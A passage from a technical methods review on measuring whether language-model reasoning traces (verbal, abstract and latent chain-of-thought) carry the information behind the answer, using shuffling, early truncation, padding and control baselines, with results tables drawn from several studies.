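Researchers can also remove the question, which makes it much harder for the model to solve the problem from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B still scored 91.3% on AIME with the question removed and the lines shuffled, so it must have taken its answers from the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same method with traces that contained errors. Models, especially larger ones, still reached some correct answers without the question, so a correct answer after a damaged trace does not always mean the model re-reasoned. The method would be hard to apply to abstract traces, because the model has always had the question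 when reading them.

### Scoring the answers

The usual measure is accuracy with the original traces minus accuracy with the shuffled ones. Chen and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of successful runs, leaving out failed ones, so their percentages can have slightly different denominators. If shuffled traces cause more failures than original ones, this could hide part of the damage.

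Yu and colleagues measure probability instead of accuracy. Their score for a trace is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(s̃_j),

where s is the original trace, s̃_1 to s̃_M are the shuffled versions, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will usually still give it and accuracy may not change, but F will be ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. This makes F more sensitive than accuracy. It also leaves no room for re-reasoning, because the model writes nothing new. But it measures loyalty to the original answer, whether or not that answer was right, so accuracy should be reported alongside it.

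If the model still answers correctly with a shuffled trace, either it didn't need the trace or the trace contains what it needs in a form that doesn't depend on order. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on how the model reads the trace as well as on what the trace contains.

He et al. prove this with two models that write identical traces. The task is to combine a series of rotations into one of 60 possible results. Each trace lists the running result after every rotation and then repeats the final result many times. One model answers with the most common symbol in the trace, so shuffling doesn't affect it. The other checks that the trace is in the expected order and gives a fixed answer if it isn't, so shuffling reduces its accuracy to roughly one in 60.

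They built these two models by hand. When they instead trained two models to imitate a third model's traces, both reacted to shuffling in the same way. Such extreme pairs may so be rare among trained models, but the example shows that we can't infer a property of the code directly from the size of a drop.

### What Abstract Chain-of-Thought loses

Ramji and colleagues shuffled traces from four versions of Qwen3-8B. Each table cell gives the score with the original traces, the score with shuffled traces, and the change. HotpotQA uses F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

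| Type of trace | MATH-500 (accuracy) | AlpacaEval (win rate) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, before RL | 87.4 → 83.2 (−4.2) | 55.6 → 51.9 (−3.7) | 53.3 → 48.0 (−5.3) |
| Abstract, after RL | 90.6 → 82.8 (−7.8) | 60.3 → 54.3 (−6.0) | 57.9 → 49.2 (−8.7) |
| Verbal, before RL | 89.8 → 81.8 (−8.0) | 57.0 → 51.9 (−5.1) | 54.8 → 48.7 (−6.1) |
| Verbal, after RL | 92.6 → 81.6 (−11.0) | 58.4 → 50.4 (−8.0) | 58.1 → 47.6 (−10.5) |

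Shuffling lowers every score, and the drop is larger after reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks, as Ramji and colleagues expected. Reinforcement learning probably also made the most common symbol even more common, so shuffling would change the sequence less. The true increase in sensitivity to order may therefore be larger than the table shows.

The shuffled scores also help show where the gains from reinforcement learning came from. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised the abstract model's score by 3.2 points with original traces but lowered it by 0.4 with shuffled ones. On AlpacaEval, the score rose by 4.7 points with original traces and 2.4 with shuffled ones. About half of that gain remained without the right order, probably because the model had become better at writing responses. On HotpotQA, the score rose by 4.6 points with original traces and 1.2 with shuffled ones.

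The verbal and abstract rows are not directly comparable, because Ramji and colleagues shuffled verbal traces by line and abstract traces by token. Shuffling lines leaves every sentence readable. Shuffling the tokens of a verbal trace would almost certainly have done far more damage, judging by He and colleagues' results with a version of Qwen3-8B they trained with reinforcement learning. With forced answers on MATH-500, their model scored 85.3% with its original traces, 83.9% with shuffled sentences and 27.1% with shuffled tokens.

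Text traces lose 58 points in that test, while abstract traces lose 7.8 when their tokens are shuffled. Part of the difference is due to free answering. Also, a text token is often only a fragment of a word, whereas an abstract symbol might stand for a whole idea. Still, the table probably makes the two kinds of trace look more alike than they are. Ramji and colleagues say the abstract model's growing sensitivity resembles natural language more closely, but shuffling both kinds of trace by token would probably have widened the gap between them.

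### Shuffling verbal traces at several scales

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed shuffling experiment on written reasoning. They tested three models on AIME 2025, CodeElo and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). Each model read only its own traces. The scores below are percentages, and all except those in the last row come from forced answers.

| What the model received | AIME: OLMo | AIME: GPT-OSS | AIME: DeepSeek | CodeElo: OLMo | CodeElo: GPT-OSS | CodeElo: DeepSeek |
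|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Words shuffled within lines | 72.0 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 36.0 | 65.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| No trace | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
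| No trace, free answer | 28.3 | 7.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 23.2 | 4.2 |

On AIME, the effect of shuffling depends almost entirely on which unit is shuffled. Shuffling lines does almost no harm, shuffling words does more, and shuffling tokens ruins performance. Two of the models could still handle completely shuffled words, perhaps because every number stayed intact, but GPT-OSS lost 29 points.

The paper's headline result, that shuffling lines lowers the score by less than 0.5 points, holds for only five of the nine combinations of model and subject. Three of the four exceptions are on CodeElo, and the other is OLMo, which lost 2.5 points on the science questions. Programs depend on the order of their lines, so it makes sense that reasoning about them would suffer most.

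OLMo scored 0.3% on CodeElo with a word-shuffled trace and 7.6% with no trace. Missing information can't explain a result below the no-trace score, so the shuffled text must have interfered with the answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo that was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. It scored 78.3% on AIME with its lines in order and 78.7% with them shuffled. The ability to use disordered text therefore seems to come from pretraining. Abstract tokens don't appear in pretraining, so a model has had much less opportunity to learn to use them out of order.

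### Why line shuffling hurt one set of verbal traces and not the other

Ramji and colleagues found that shuffling the lines of verbal traces lowered mathematics scores by 8 to 11 points, while Chen and colleagues found almost no drop. The two studies used different models and problems, but some differences in their traces and procedures are more informative.

The effect of shuffling a trace's lines depends partly on how often the trace states its answer. Chen and colleagues print a trace that gives its answer, 70, seven times, mostly in short lines such as "Thus answer 70", so the answer remains visible in any order. The verbal traces that Ramji and colleagues print also state their answers, but sometimes only once. In one, the model counts five-digit numbers by splitting them into two cases. Each case has a heading that reads "Final count", with the number on a separate line, and the total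 appears only at the end. After a shuffle, it would be hard to tell which count belongs to which case.

Chen and colleagues tested how much these other clues matter by hiding parts of GPT-OSS's traces on AIME and then shuffling the lines.

| What was hidden | Lines in order | Lines shuffled | Cost of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% | 0.4 |
| The answer | 73.3% | 71.3% | 2.0 |
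| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% | 5.4 |
| All letters and the answer | 68.1% | 51.8% | 16.3 |
| All letters and the question | 92.8% | 54.0% | 38.8 |

The drop from shuffling grows from under half a point to almost 39 points as other sources of information disappear. So GPT-OSS can use the order of the lines, but it usually doesn't need to. Chen and colleagues conclude that models treat a chain of reasoning roughly as an unordered set of constraints, which fits the top row much better than the bottom one. In a test of abstract tokens, a small drop may therefore only show that the model had another way to reach the answer.

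Length probably matters too. The verbal models that Ramji and colleagues tested averaged about 1,500 to 1,700 tokens on MATH-500, including the response. Reasoning models often write much longer traces on problems as hard as AIME, and they tend to check and restate their results. Shuffling should do less damage to a long trace with many restatements than to a short one that states each result once. Chen and colleagues don't give the lengths of their traces, so this is hard to confirm.

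The difference in answering mode would predict the opposite result. Ramji and colleagues allowed free answers, which should have let their models recover from a shuffle by reasoning again, yet they found the larger drop. Possibly, a model answering freely sometimes follows the shuffled trace into an error, while a model forced to answer just copies a result already in the trace.

Training may matter as much as any of these. He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of traces from 19 models that they had trained with reinforcement learning, using MATH-500 and forced answers throughout. Qwen3-8B lost 1.4 points after 45 training steps, but after 255 steps with the same kind of reward it lost 9.2 points, falling from 78.2% to 69.0%. The larger drop is close to what Ramji and colleagues found for verbal traces, but none of the other models lost more than four points. He and colleagues call sentence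 shuffling harmless, which is true of most of their models but not of this one. The drops for the two versions of Qwen3-8B differ by almost eight points, which is as large as the drop that Ramji and colleagues take as evidence of compositional behavior.

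## Running the early-truncation test

In an early-truncation test, a researcher cuts a trace off after k elements and makes the model answer from what is left. The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model generate a trace for each problem, and store it.
2. Keep the first k elements and delete the rest.
3. Add the marker that closes the trace, force an answer, and record it.
4. Repeat this for several values of k, including zero and the full length.
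5. Plot accuracy against k.

At k = 0 the model has no trace, so comparing its accuracy there with its full-trace accuracy shows how much the trace could contribute. The other values of k should be close together near zero, because a few symbols may provide most of the trace's benefit. For abstract traces, a reasonable set would be 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 96.

Forcing the answer matters because a model that answers freely can reason again in its response. Whether it does can depend on details of its training. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, gave Coconut fewer vectors than usual without forcing an answer. Coconut's early training stages teach it to write the missing steps in words, but the model often answered immediately, probably because the later stages had overwritten what it learned earlier. When they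 mixed examples from the early stages into the later ones, the model went back to writing out the missing steps. With free answers, the same cut could therefore appear to harm one version of Coconut but not the other.

### Early answering in written reasoning

The test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to find out how often a model's answer is already settled before it writes its reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each sample at every sentence boundary, starting before the first sentence, then asked the model for an answer and checked whether it matched the answer given with the full reasoning.

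They summarized each curve by the area above it. Suppose a model gives its final answer 40% of the time with no reasoning sentences, and 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time with one, two, three and four sentences. Joining these points with straight lines and setting the full trace's length to 1 gives an area of 0.35 above the curve. A model that never changed its answer would score 0.

The areas ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-largest area, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. Most of the changes must have canceled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. An accuracy curve for LogiQA could look almost flat even though the model was using its reasoning, so the share of unchanged answers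 is worth plotting too.

Newer models write much longer traces, and their answers often settle early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Averaged over their datasets, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. That percentage may well be higher for mathematics alone. The average includes a task where the model picks a tool from a list and almost never changes its choice. For numerical problems, they also compared only the most likely next token, so two different answers that start with the same token would count as the same.

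### First match and stable match

An answer can appear, disappear and come back, so there is more than one way to say when it settled. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use two measures. First match is the smallest number of reasoning tokens at which the model gives the same answer as it does with its full trace. Stable match is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes. Suppose a model with six latent vectors gives these answers:

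| Vectors kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 30 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first match is at two vectors, or 33% of the trace, and the stable match is at four, or 67%. Both measures compare the truncated answers with the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct.

A lucky guess can make the first match come too early. On a true-or-false question, a coin flip matches the final answer half of the time. The stable match can come too late, because one brief change of answer near the end can delay it a lot. Datta and colleagues found about three such changes per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They smooth out these changes by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of steps. If the answers are D, D, D, B, D, D, the stable match comes at the fifth answer, but a rule that requires two steps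 in a row treats the answer as D throughout. This smoothing is sensible for traces with dozens of sentences, but it could hide a real change when there are only six vectors.

*Drop the Act* (2026) defines a "commitment point" as the earliest cut at which the model gives the correct answer. If the correct answer in the table were 40, the commitment point would be at one vector, even though the model went on to answer 70. Every later step would count as performative, including the ones that led the model to its mistake. It helps to check which of these definitions published figures use before comparing them.

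### Latent tokens that models can do without

Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured both kinds of match for Coconut, CODI and models that reason in words. GSM8k-Aug is an expanded set of grade-school word problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories, with premises such as "every yumpus is a terpus". The table shows the average stable match as a percentage of the full trace.

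| Model and dataset | Verbal | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8k-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, verbal models need 47% to 98% of their reasoning before the answer stops changing, while the latent models, Coconut and CODI, need almost none of theirs. On the word problems, the latent models need some of their vectors.

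Yet Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly. Coconut also trains on written solutions, which the direct model never sees, so the gap could come from the training data instead of the latent vectors. To separate these explanations, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can answer with no trace, with a verbal trace, or with latent vectors. A control token selects the mode, and all three modes share the same weights and training data. The table gives the accuracy of each mode.

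| Multi-mode model | ProsQA, no trace | ProsQA, latent | GSM8k-Aug, no trace | GSM8k-Aug, latent | GSM8k-Aug, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

On ProsQA, the advantage of latent reasoning over answering directly disappears. The gap evidently came from the training.

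The word-problem columns give reason for caution about truncation tests in general. A model that has always had a trace may do badly without one simply because it never learned to answer directly. On GSM8k-Aug, the latent models' answers changed when their vectors were removed. But when the same model had also practiced answering directly, the vectors added at most 5.9 points and in two cases lowered the score. This comparison may somewhat understate the vectors' benefit, since Coconut with GPT-2 scored 33.1% on these problems when it trained on latent reasoning alone, and 22.1% when latent reasoning was one of three modes. With Llama, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that CODI's vectors lowered the score by 2.4 points, while an earlier experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, whose method they followed, found a gain of 4.9.

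### Shortcuts under weak and strong supervision

Cui and colleagues ran truncation tests on four latent methods and looked for shortcuts, ways of reaching the answer from the question without the latent steps. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, because their training sets no target for what each vector should contain. The other two methods, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, have stronger supervision. SIM-CoT trains a decoder to recover a written step from each vector, and CoLaR trains its vectors to match averages over groups of text tokens.

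On ProsQA, accuracy barely changed with the number of latent steps for any method except CoLaR, even at zero steps. CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance on a question with two options, and to nearly zero on word problems. The paper concludes that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. SIM-CoT doesn't fit this conclusion well, because its supervision is strong and its ProsQA accuracy still barely changed. Although CoLaR depended on its latent vectors, it scored 25.2% on the word problems with Llama, compared with 55.6% for CODI.

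Llama scores 30.1% on GSM8k-Aug when trained to answer directly, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe. CODI with Llama still scored around 30% on word problems with no latent steps. Cui and colleagues count that score as evidence of a shortcut, but the simpler explanation is that a model of this size can solve about a third of these problems without intermediate steps and needs the latent vectors for some of the others.

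To check their results, Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent embedding just before the answer, about a hundred times larger than the embedding. With Llama on ProsQA, Coconut's accuracy stayed at 99.4% and SIM-CoT's fell only from 100% to 97.6%, while CoLaR's fell from 98.2% to 60.9%. Verbal reasoning fell from 90.6% to 0.4%, which is far below chance for a two-option question, so the noise must have stopped the verbal model from producing a usable answer. The verbal result is therefore poor evidence of how much information the verbal trace carried, but the nearly unchanged results for Coconut and SIM-CoT are still convincing.

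### What Abstract Chain-of-Thought loses when cut

Ramji and colleagues cut traces from Qwen3-8B after 64, 48 and 32 tokens, added the closing marker and let the model respond freely. Both models in the table had gone through reinforcement learning. The last column compares the 32-token score with the full trace.

| Benchmark and trace | Full | 64 | 48 | 32 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, verbal | 92.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 80.9 | −11.7 |
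| MATH-500, abstract | 90.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 84.6 | −6.2 |
| AlpacaEval, verbal | 58.4 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 53.4 | −5.0 |
| AlpacaEval, abstract | 60.6 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | −5.1 |
| HotpotQA, verbal | 58.1 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 51.0 | −7.1 |
| HotpotQA, abstract | 58.6 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 52.4 | −6.2 |

Ramji and colleagues describe the abstract model's losses as "a more graceful degradation" and explain that it has learned to reason in a short, bounded trace. On MATH-500, the abstract model loses only about half as much as the verbal one, but on HotpotQA the difference is under a point, and on AlpacaEval the abstract model loses slightly more at every cut. They acknowledge that the losses are similar on those last two benchmarks.

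The abstract losses may also be an average over cut and uncut traces. Cutting at 64 symbols does nothing to a trace with 50. If half of the MATH-500 traces were that short, the 3.7-point drop at 64 would come entirely from the other half, which would have lost 7.4 points. The paper doesn't give the distribution of trace lengths, so a replication should report what share of the traces each cut shortened.

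Reinforcement learning made both models more sensitive to truncation. It raised the abstract model's MATH-500 score by 3.2 points with full traces but by only 0.8 with the first 32 symbols, so most of the gain depends on later symbols. It raised the verbal model's score by 2.8 points with full traces but lowered it by 2.0 with 32 tokens.

### Equal counts and equal fractions

Cutting a trace to its first 32 tokens keeps a much smaller share of a verbal trace than of an abstract one. The verbal model averaged 1,671 tokens per problem on MATH-500, most of them presumably in the trace, so the cut keeps roughly 2% of its reasoning. An abstract trace has at most 128 symbols, so the same cut keeps at least a quarter of it.

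The first two percent of a verbal trace may contain no reasoning. In the trace about five-digit numbers that Ramji and colleagues print, roughly the first 30 tokens restate the question. The verbal model's score at 32 tokens is therefore probably close to what it would score with an empty trace. The MATH-500 comparison is thus between a model that lost nearly all of its trace and one that lost at most three quarters.

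The differences between benchmarks fit this explanation. The verbal model averaged only 735 tokens on HotpotQA and 496 on AlpacaEval, and its losses when cut to 32 tokens shrink in the same order. As the verbal traces get shorter, the abstract model's advantage shrinks and then disappears.

A fairer comparison cuts every trace at the same fraction of its own length. If problem i has a trace of length L_i, the researcher keeps

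k_i = q × L_i,

rounded to a whole number, and plots accuracy against q for values such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At q = 0.25, a 128-symbol abstract trace keeps 32 symbols and a 1,600-token verbal trace keeps 400 tokens. At q = 0.02, the abstract trace keeps only two or three symbols. Ramji and colleagues tested neither a 400-token verbal cut nor a three-symbol abstract one.

Fixed counts are still the right choice for comparing models on a budget of 32 tokens, where the abstract model clearly does better on MATH-500. Fractions are better for testing whether the useful part of a trace is spread evenly or concentrated at one end. They also avoid a bias in fixed cuts, which remove more from long traces, often those for hard problems.

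Even equal fractions leave out how much each trace was worth to begin with. A researcher can correct for this by calculating the share of the trace's benefit that survives the cut:

R(k) = (A(k) − A(0)) / (A(full) − A(0)),

where A(k) is the accuracy with k elements. Ramji and colleagues report no result for k = 0, so nobody can calculate this for their model. If the abstract model scored 84% with an empty trace, the first 32 symbols would provide only 9% of the benefit. If it scored 60%, they would provide 80%. "Graceful" would be a fair description in the second case but not in the first, where the trace has lost nearly all of its value by the time it is down to 32 symbols.

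In the published results, accuracy falls by 2.5 points between 64 and 32 symbols. An equal drop between 32 and 0 would leave accuracy at about 82% with an empty trace. But accuracy could just as easily drop sharply as k approaches zero, so small values of k are worth testing.

### What a truncation curve leaves open

A truncation curve shows when an answer becomes fixed under forced answering. It doesn't show whether the later tokens built on the earlier ones.

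Two models can produce identical truncation curves even if only one reasons in steps that depend on each other. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of problems that need one, two, three and four symbols. One model uses its symbols as successive operations, each applied to the result of the one before. The other uses them as separate clues and can answer once it has them all. If neither model makes lucky guesses, both score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% as k goes from zero to four.

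Lanham and colleagues came closer to testing for this kind of dependence when they put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. The area over the curve was larger than for truncation on all eight sets of questions. On AQuA, it was 0.52, compared with 0.44 for truncation. A researcher could do the same with abstract tokens by replacing one symbol and having the model generate the rest. If the later symbols never changed, they could hardly depend on the replaced one. If they did change, the researcher would still have to work out whether the changes made sense.

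An answer can also settle early even when the rest of the trace is useful. The later tokens might check the answer and usually confirm it. Datta and colleagues call tokens after the final change redundant, but their early-stopping methods reduce accuracy by about 2% while saving 500 tokens per query. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that a latent model might still search through possibilities when it has all its vectors, even if it can reach the same answer without them.

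A correct answer after a cut also doesn't mean that the remaining trace supports it. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) describes cases where a model stopped early and answered correctly, but the shortened reasoning did not logically lead to that answer. Truncation addresses only whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. *Drop the Act* distinguishes this from whether the written premises entail the answer and whether the steps caused the model's internal computation.

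*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that asking for only the answer may make a model process the question differently from when it reasons. A poor score at k = 0 could then partly reflect the forced-answer format. Running the full trace through the same format helps detect this, but can't rule out a problem that arises only when the trace is short.

### Padding the trace back to its original length

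Cutting a trace removes positions as well as symbols. A trace cut from 128 symbols to 32 leaves the model with 96 fewer positions at which to compute before it answers. If accuracy falls, the missing symbols may have carried information, or the model may have needed the extra positions for computation. Some models can learn to compute at positions filled with meaningless tokens.

To separate the effect of losing content from that of losing positions, a researcher can keep the first k symbols and fill the remaining places with padding. The drop in score from the full trace to the padded one measures the effect of the lost content, and the further drop from the padded trace to the cut one measures the effect of the lost positions. For example, the abstract model fell from 90.8% to 84.6% with 32 symbols. If it scored 88.0% with padding, the missing content would account for 2.8 points of the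 loss and the missing positions for 3.4. Ramji and colleagues don't report a padded condition, so the actual split is unknown.

The padding goes after the kept symbols and before the closing marker. A model can attend only to earlier positions, so it could not use the kept symbols when processing padding placed before them. This arrangement also keeps the closing marker at its usual distance from the question.

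Choosing the padding is harder. Random abstract symbols are familiar to the model but may carry meanings that mislead it. Repeating F, the most common symbol, has the same risk. A new token has no meaning, but its unfamiliarity can lower accuracy by itself. When Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with strings of dots, accuracy never rose, and on some tasks it fell slightly, possibly because the model had not seen such strings in training. It is best to try at least two kinds of padding and check whether the results agree.

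When the reasoning tokens are continuous vectors, an average can serve as padding. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent vector with the mean of the vectors at the same position in other problems, which keeps every position but removes problem-specific information. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8k-Aug it fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points, so the vectors there must carry content that the model uses.

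For CODI with Llama, averaging the vectors lowered accuracy on word problems from 56% to 31%. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, removing the vectors altogether left accuracy at around 30%. The figures come from separate training runs, but they suggest that six positions without useful content add almost nothing to this model's accuracy. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has up to 128 positions and a different training method, so it would need its own padded test.

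## Control conditions that separate content, extra computation and unfamiliar input

Shuffling keeps every token in the trace, so unlike truncation, it doesn't remove positions. But it can lower accuracy even when the tokens carry no information about the problem.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) measured how filler tokens affect DeepSeek V3's accuracy. The model answered questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" without writing out any reasoning. It got 54% right with nothing between the question and the answer, and about 72% right with 100 to 500 dots, or a similar run of ordered numbers or letters, between them. When the numbers or letters were scrambled, accuracy leveled off about ten points lower.

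Scrambling the counting sequence removed about half of the benefit, but it can't have removed content, because the sequence contains nothing about Mozart in any order. Ramji and colleagues' abstract model lost 7.8 points on MATH-500 when they shuffled its traces. The models and tasks are too different to compare the two figures closely, but a drop of that size can occur even when the order of the tokens means nothing.

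Scrambled sequences are probably disruptive because they are unfamiliar. Internet text contains "1 2 3 4 5" far more often than "4 1 5 3 2", and models are less reliable on input unlike their training data. Brauer and colleagues call the scrambled sequences disruptive but don't test why. Each of their prompts already included five worked examples with filler, so a handful of examples was not enough to remove the problem.

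### The same problem in feature-importance research

Statisticians have met the same difficulty when measuring how much a model relies on one variable. A common method is to shuffle that variable's values across the dataset and record the loss in accuracy. Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou argued in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (2021) that this misleads when variables are correlated. Suppose a model predicts health from height and weight. Shuffling height creates people who are two meters tall and weigh 40 kilograms. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's predictions for them are close to arbitrary. The measured loss therefore mixes the value of knowing height with bad guesses about people who don't exist.

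The symbols in a trace are correlated too, because the model picks each one after reading the ones before it. Shuffling the symbols breaks these correlations in the same way.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, addresses this problem for images. Blanking out the pixels that a model supposedly relies on lowers its accuracy, but some of the drop may occur because the blanked images are unlike the training images. The paper's method, remove and retrain, trains a new model on images with those pixels blanked and measures its accuracy. Giles Hooker, Mentch and Zhou also recommend fitting at least one more model. For latent traces, this means training a model to use shuffled traces before measuring how much shuffling lowers accuracy.

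That is the most expensive of five controls, and the cheaper ones may make it unnecessary. A tester should add them in this order:

| Control | What the model reads in place of its own trace | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | Nothing | Whether the trace helps at all |
| Filler of equal length | Meaningless tokens | Extra positions for computation |
| Random symbols | A random string from the same vocabulary | The choice of symbols, as opposed to their presence |
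| Donor swap | Another problem's trace | Content about this problem, since the trace still looks normal |
| Retraining | A shuffled trace, after training on such traces | Order, without the unfamiliarity |

### Empty trace

The empty-trace baseline has to be measured on the trained model, because training on traces can teach a model to do without them. A model card from the Hugging Face account cds-jb, *Qwen3-8B — Hidden-computation filler-token organism (pointer-chasing)*, gives a clear example. Each question provides a table that maps every digit to a digit, and the model has to apply the table five times in a row, starting from a given digit. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 20% to 40% of the questions correctly with no trace and nearly all of them with written reasoning. The developer then trained it to replace its written steps with dots, one step at a time.

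The trained model still scored about 90% without the dots, even though it had appeared to use them to reason. Its layers had learned to do all five lookups in one pass. A tester who used the untrained model's 20% to 40% as the baseline would have attributed the improvement to the dots, when it came from changes to the weights during training.

The interpretation of a shuffled score also depends on the empty-trace score. The abstract model scored 82.8% on MATH-500 with shuffled traces, but its empty-trace score is unknown. If that score were 82%, shuffling would have removed nearly all of the trace's benefit. If it were 86%, the shuffled symbols would be making the model less accurate than no trace at all, and lost information would not explain all of the 7.8-point drop.

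A low score here is weaker evidence than a high one, because an empty trace can itself be unfamiliar.

### Filler of equal length

Filler tokens show how much of the gain over an empty trace comes from extra positions. The benefit differs so much between tasks that every benchmark needs its own filler baseline. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding the atomic numbers of two elements. Qwen 3 480B gained a few points on a letter-finding task and nothing on addition.

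The tester should measure filler length in tokens, because in these experiments a number could take two tokens and a dot only one. The filler also has to come after the question. Filler placed before it gave no benefit, as one would expect, since a model can't process a question before it appears in the input.

These models used filler without special training, but many others can't, including the smaller ones that latent reasoning papers usually study. For those, a fair baseline needs a second model trained with filler from the start. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) makes this comparison for a method that inserts continuous vectors into written reasoning wherever the model's confidence in the next word is low. The scores are averages over four sets of math word problems.

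| Version | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| Same training, vectors ignored at test time | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Pause tokens in place of vectors throughout | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| Raw hidden states as vectors | 44.4 | 45.3 |

Pause tokens did no better than ignoring the vectors, so the extra positions appear to have added nothing. The gaps of 11.3 points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger one must come from what the vectors contain or from training with them.

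The bottom row shows that latent tokens can be a poor baseline. In the 8B model, raw hidden states did 16 points worse than pause tokens. Liu and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between the vectors a large model produces and the ones it accepts as input. If filler beats latent tokens, that doesn't show that extra computation helps, because the latent tokens may be hurting the model's performance.

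### Random symbols from the same vocabulary

Dots and pause tokens differ from abstract tokens in ways other than content. Random strings of abstract tokens are a closer match, because the model has at least learned an embedding for each one.

Drawing all 64 symbols with equal probability produces random control traces unlike real ones, because the model uses a few symbols much more than the rest. Drawing symbols at their usual frequencies is better, and drawing each one according to how often it follows the previous symbol in real traces is better still, because it keeps neighboring pairs realistic.

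Comparing shuffled traces with frequency-matched random traces tests whether the choice of symbols matters apart from their order. A shuffled trace contains exactly the symbols the model generated for the problem, while a frequency-matched random trace contains symbols drawn at the model's average frequencies. If the model scores higher with the shuffled trace, the choice of symbols carries some information. If it scores the same with both, it probably gets nothing from the symbols without their order.

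Abstract Chain-of-Thought starts its warm-up with random strings, but by the end of reinforcement learning the model is used to traces it generated itself. Shuffling may therefore hurt more at that stage because reinforcement learning has narrowed the range of traces the model produces, which makes shuffled ones less familiar. The other explanation is that reinforcement learning has taught the model useful sequences. Replacing the trace with random symbols can't distinguish the two, because both predict that this will also hurt more after reinforcement learning.

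Experiments with images show how misleading an unfamiliar replacement can be. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models that produce a few continuous vectors as a kind of mental image before answering a question about a picture. They replaced these vectors with several kinds of uninformative dummy. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, a dataset whose answers each depend on one region of the picture. The LanteRn and Monet models were tested before reinforcement learning.

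| What the model received | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors | 62 | 73 | 78 | 76 |
| Vectors from a crop of an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 71 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 41 |
| No vectors | 60 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

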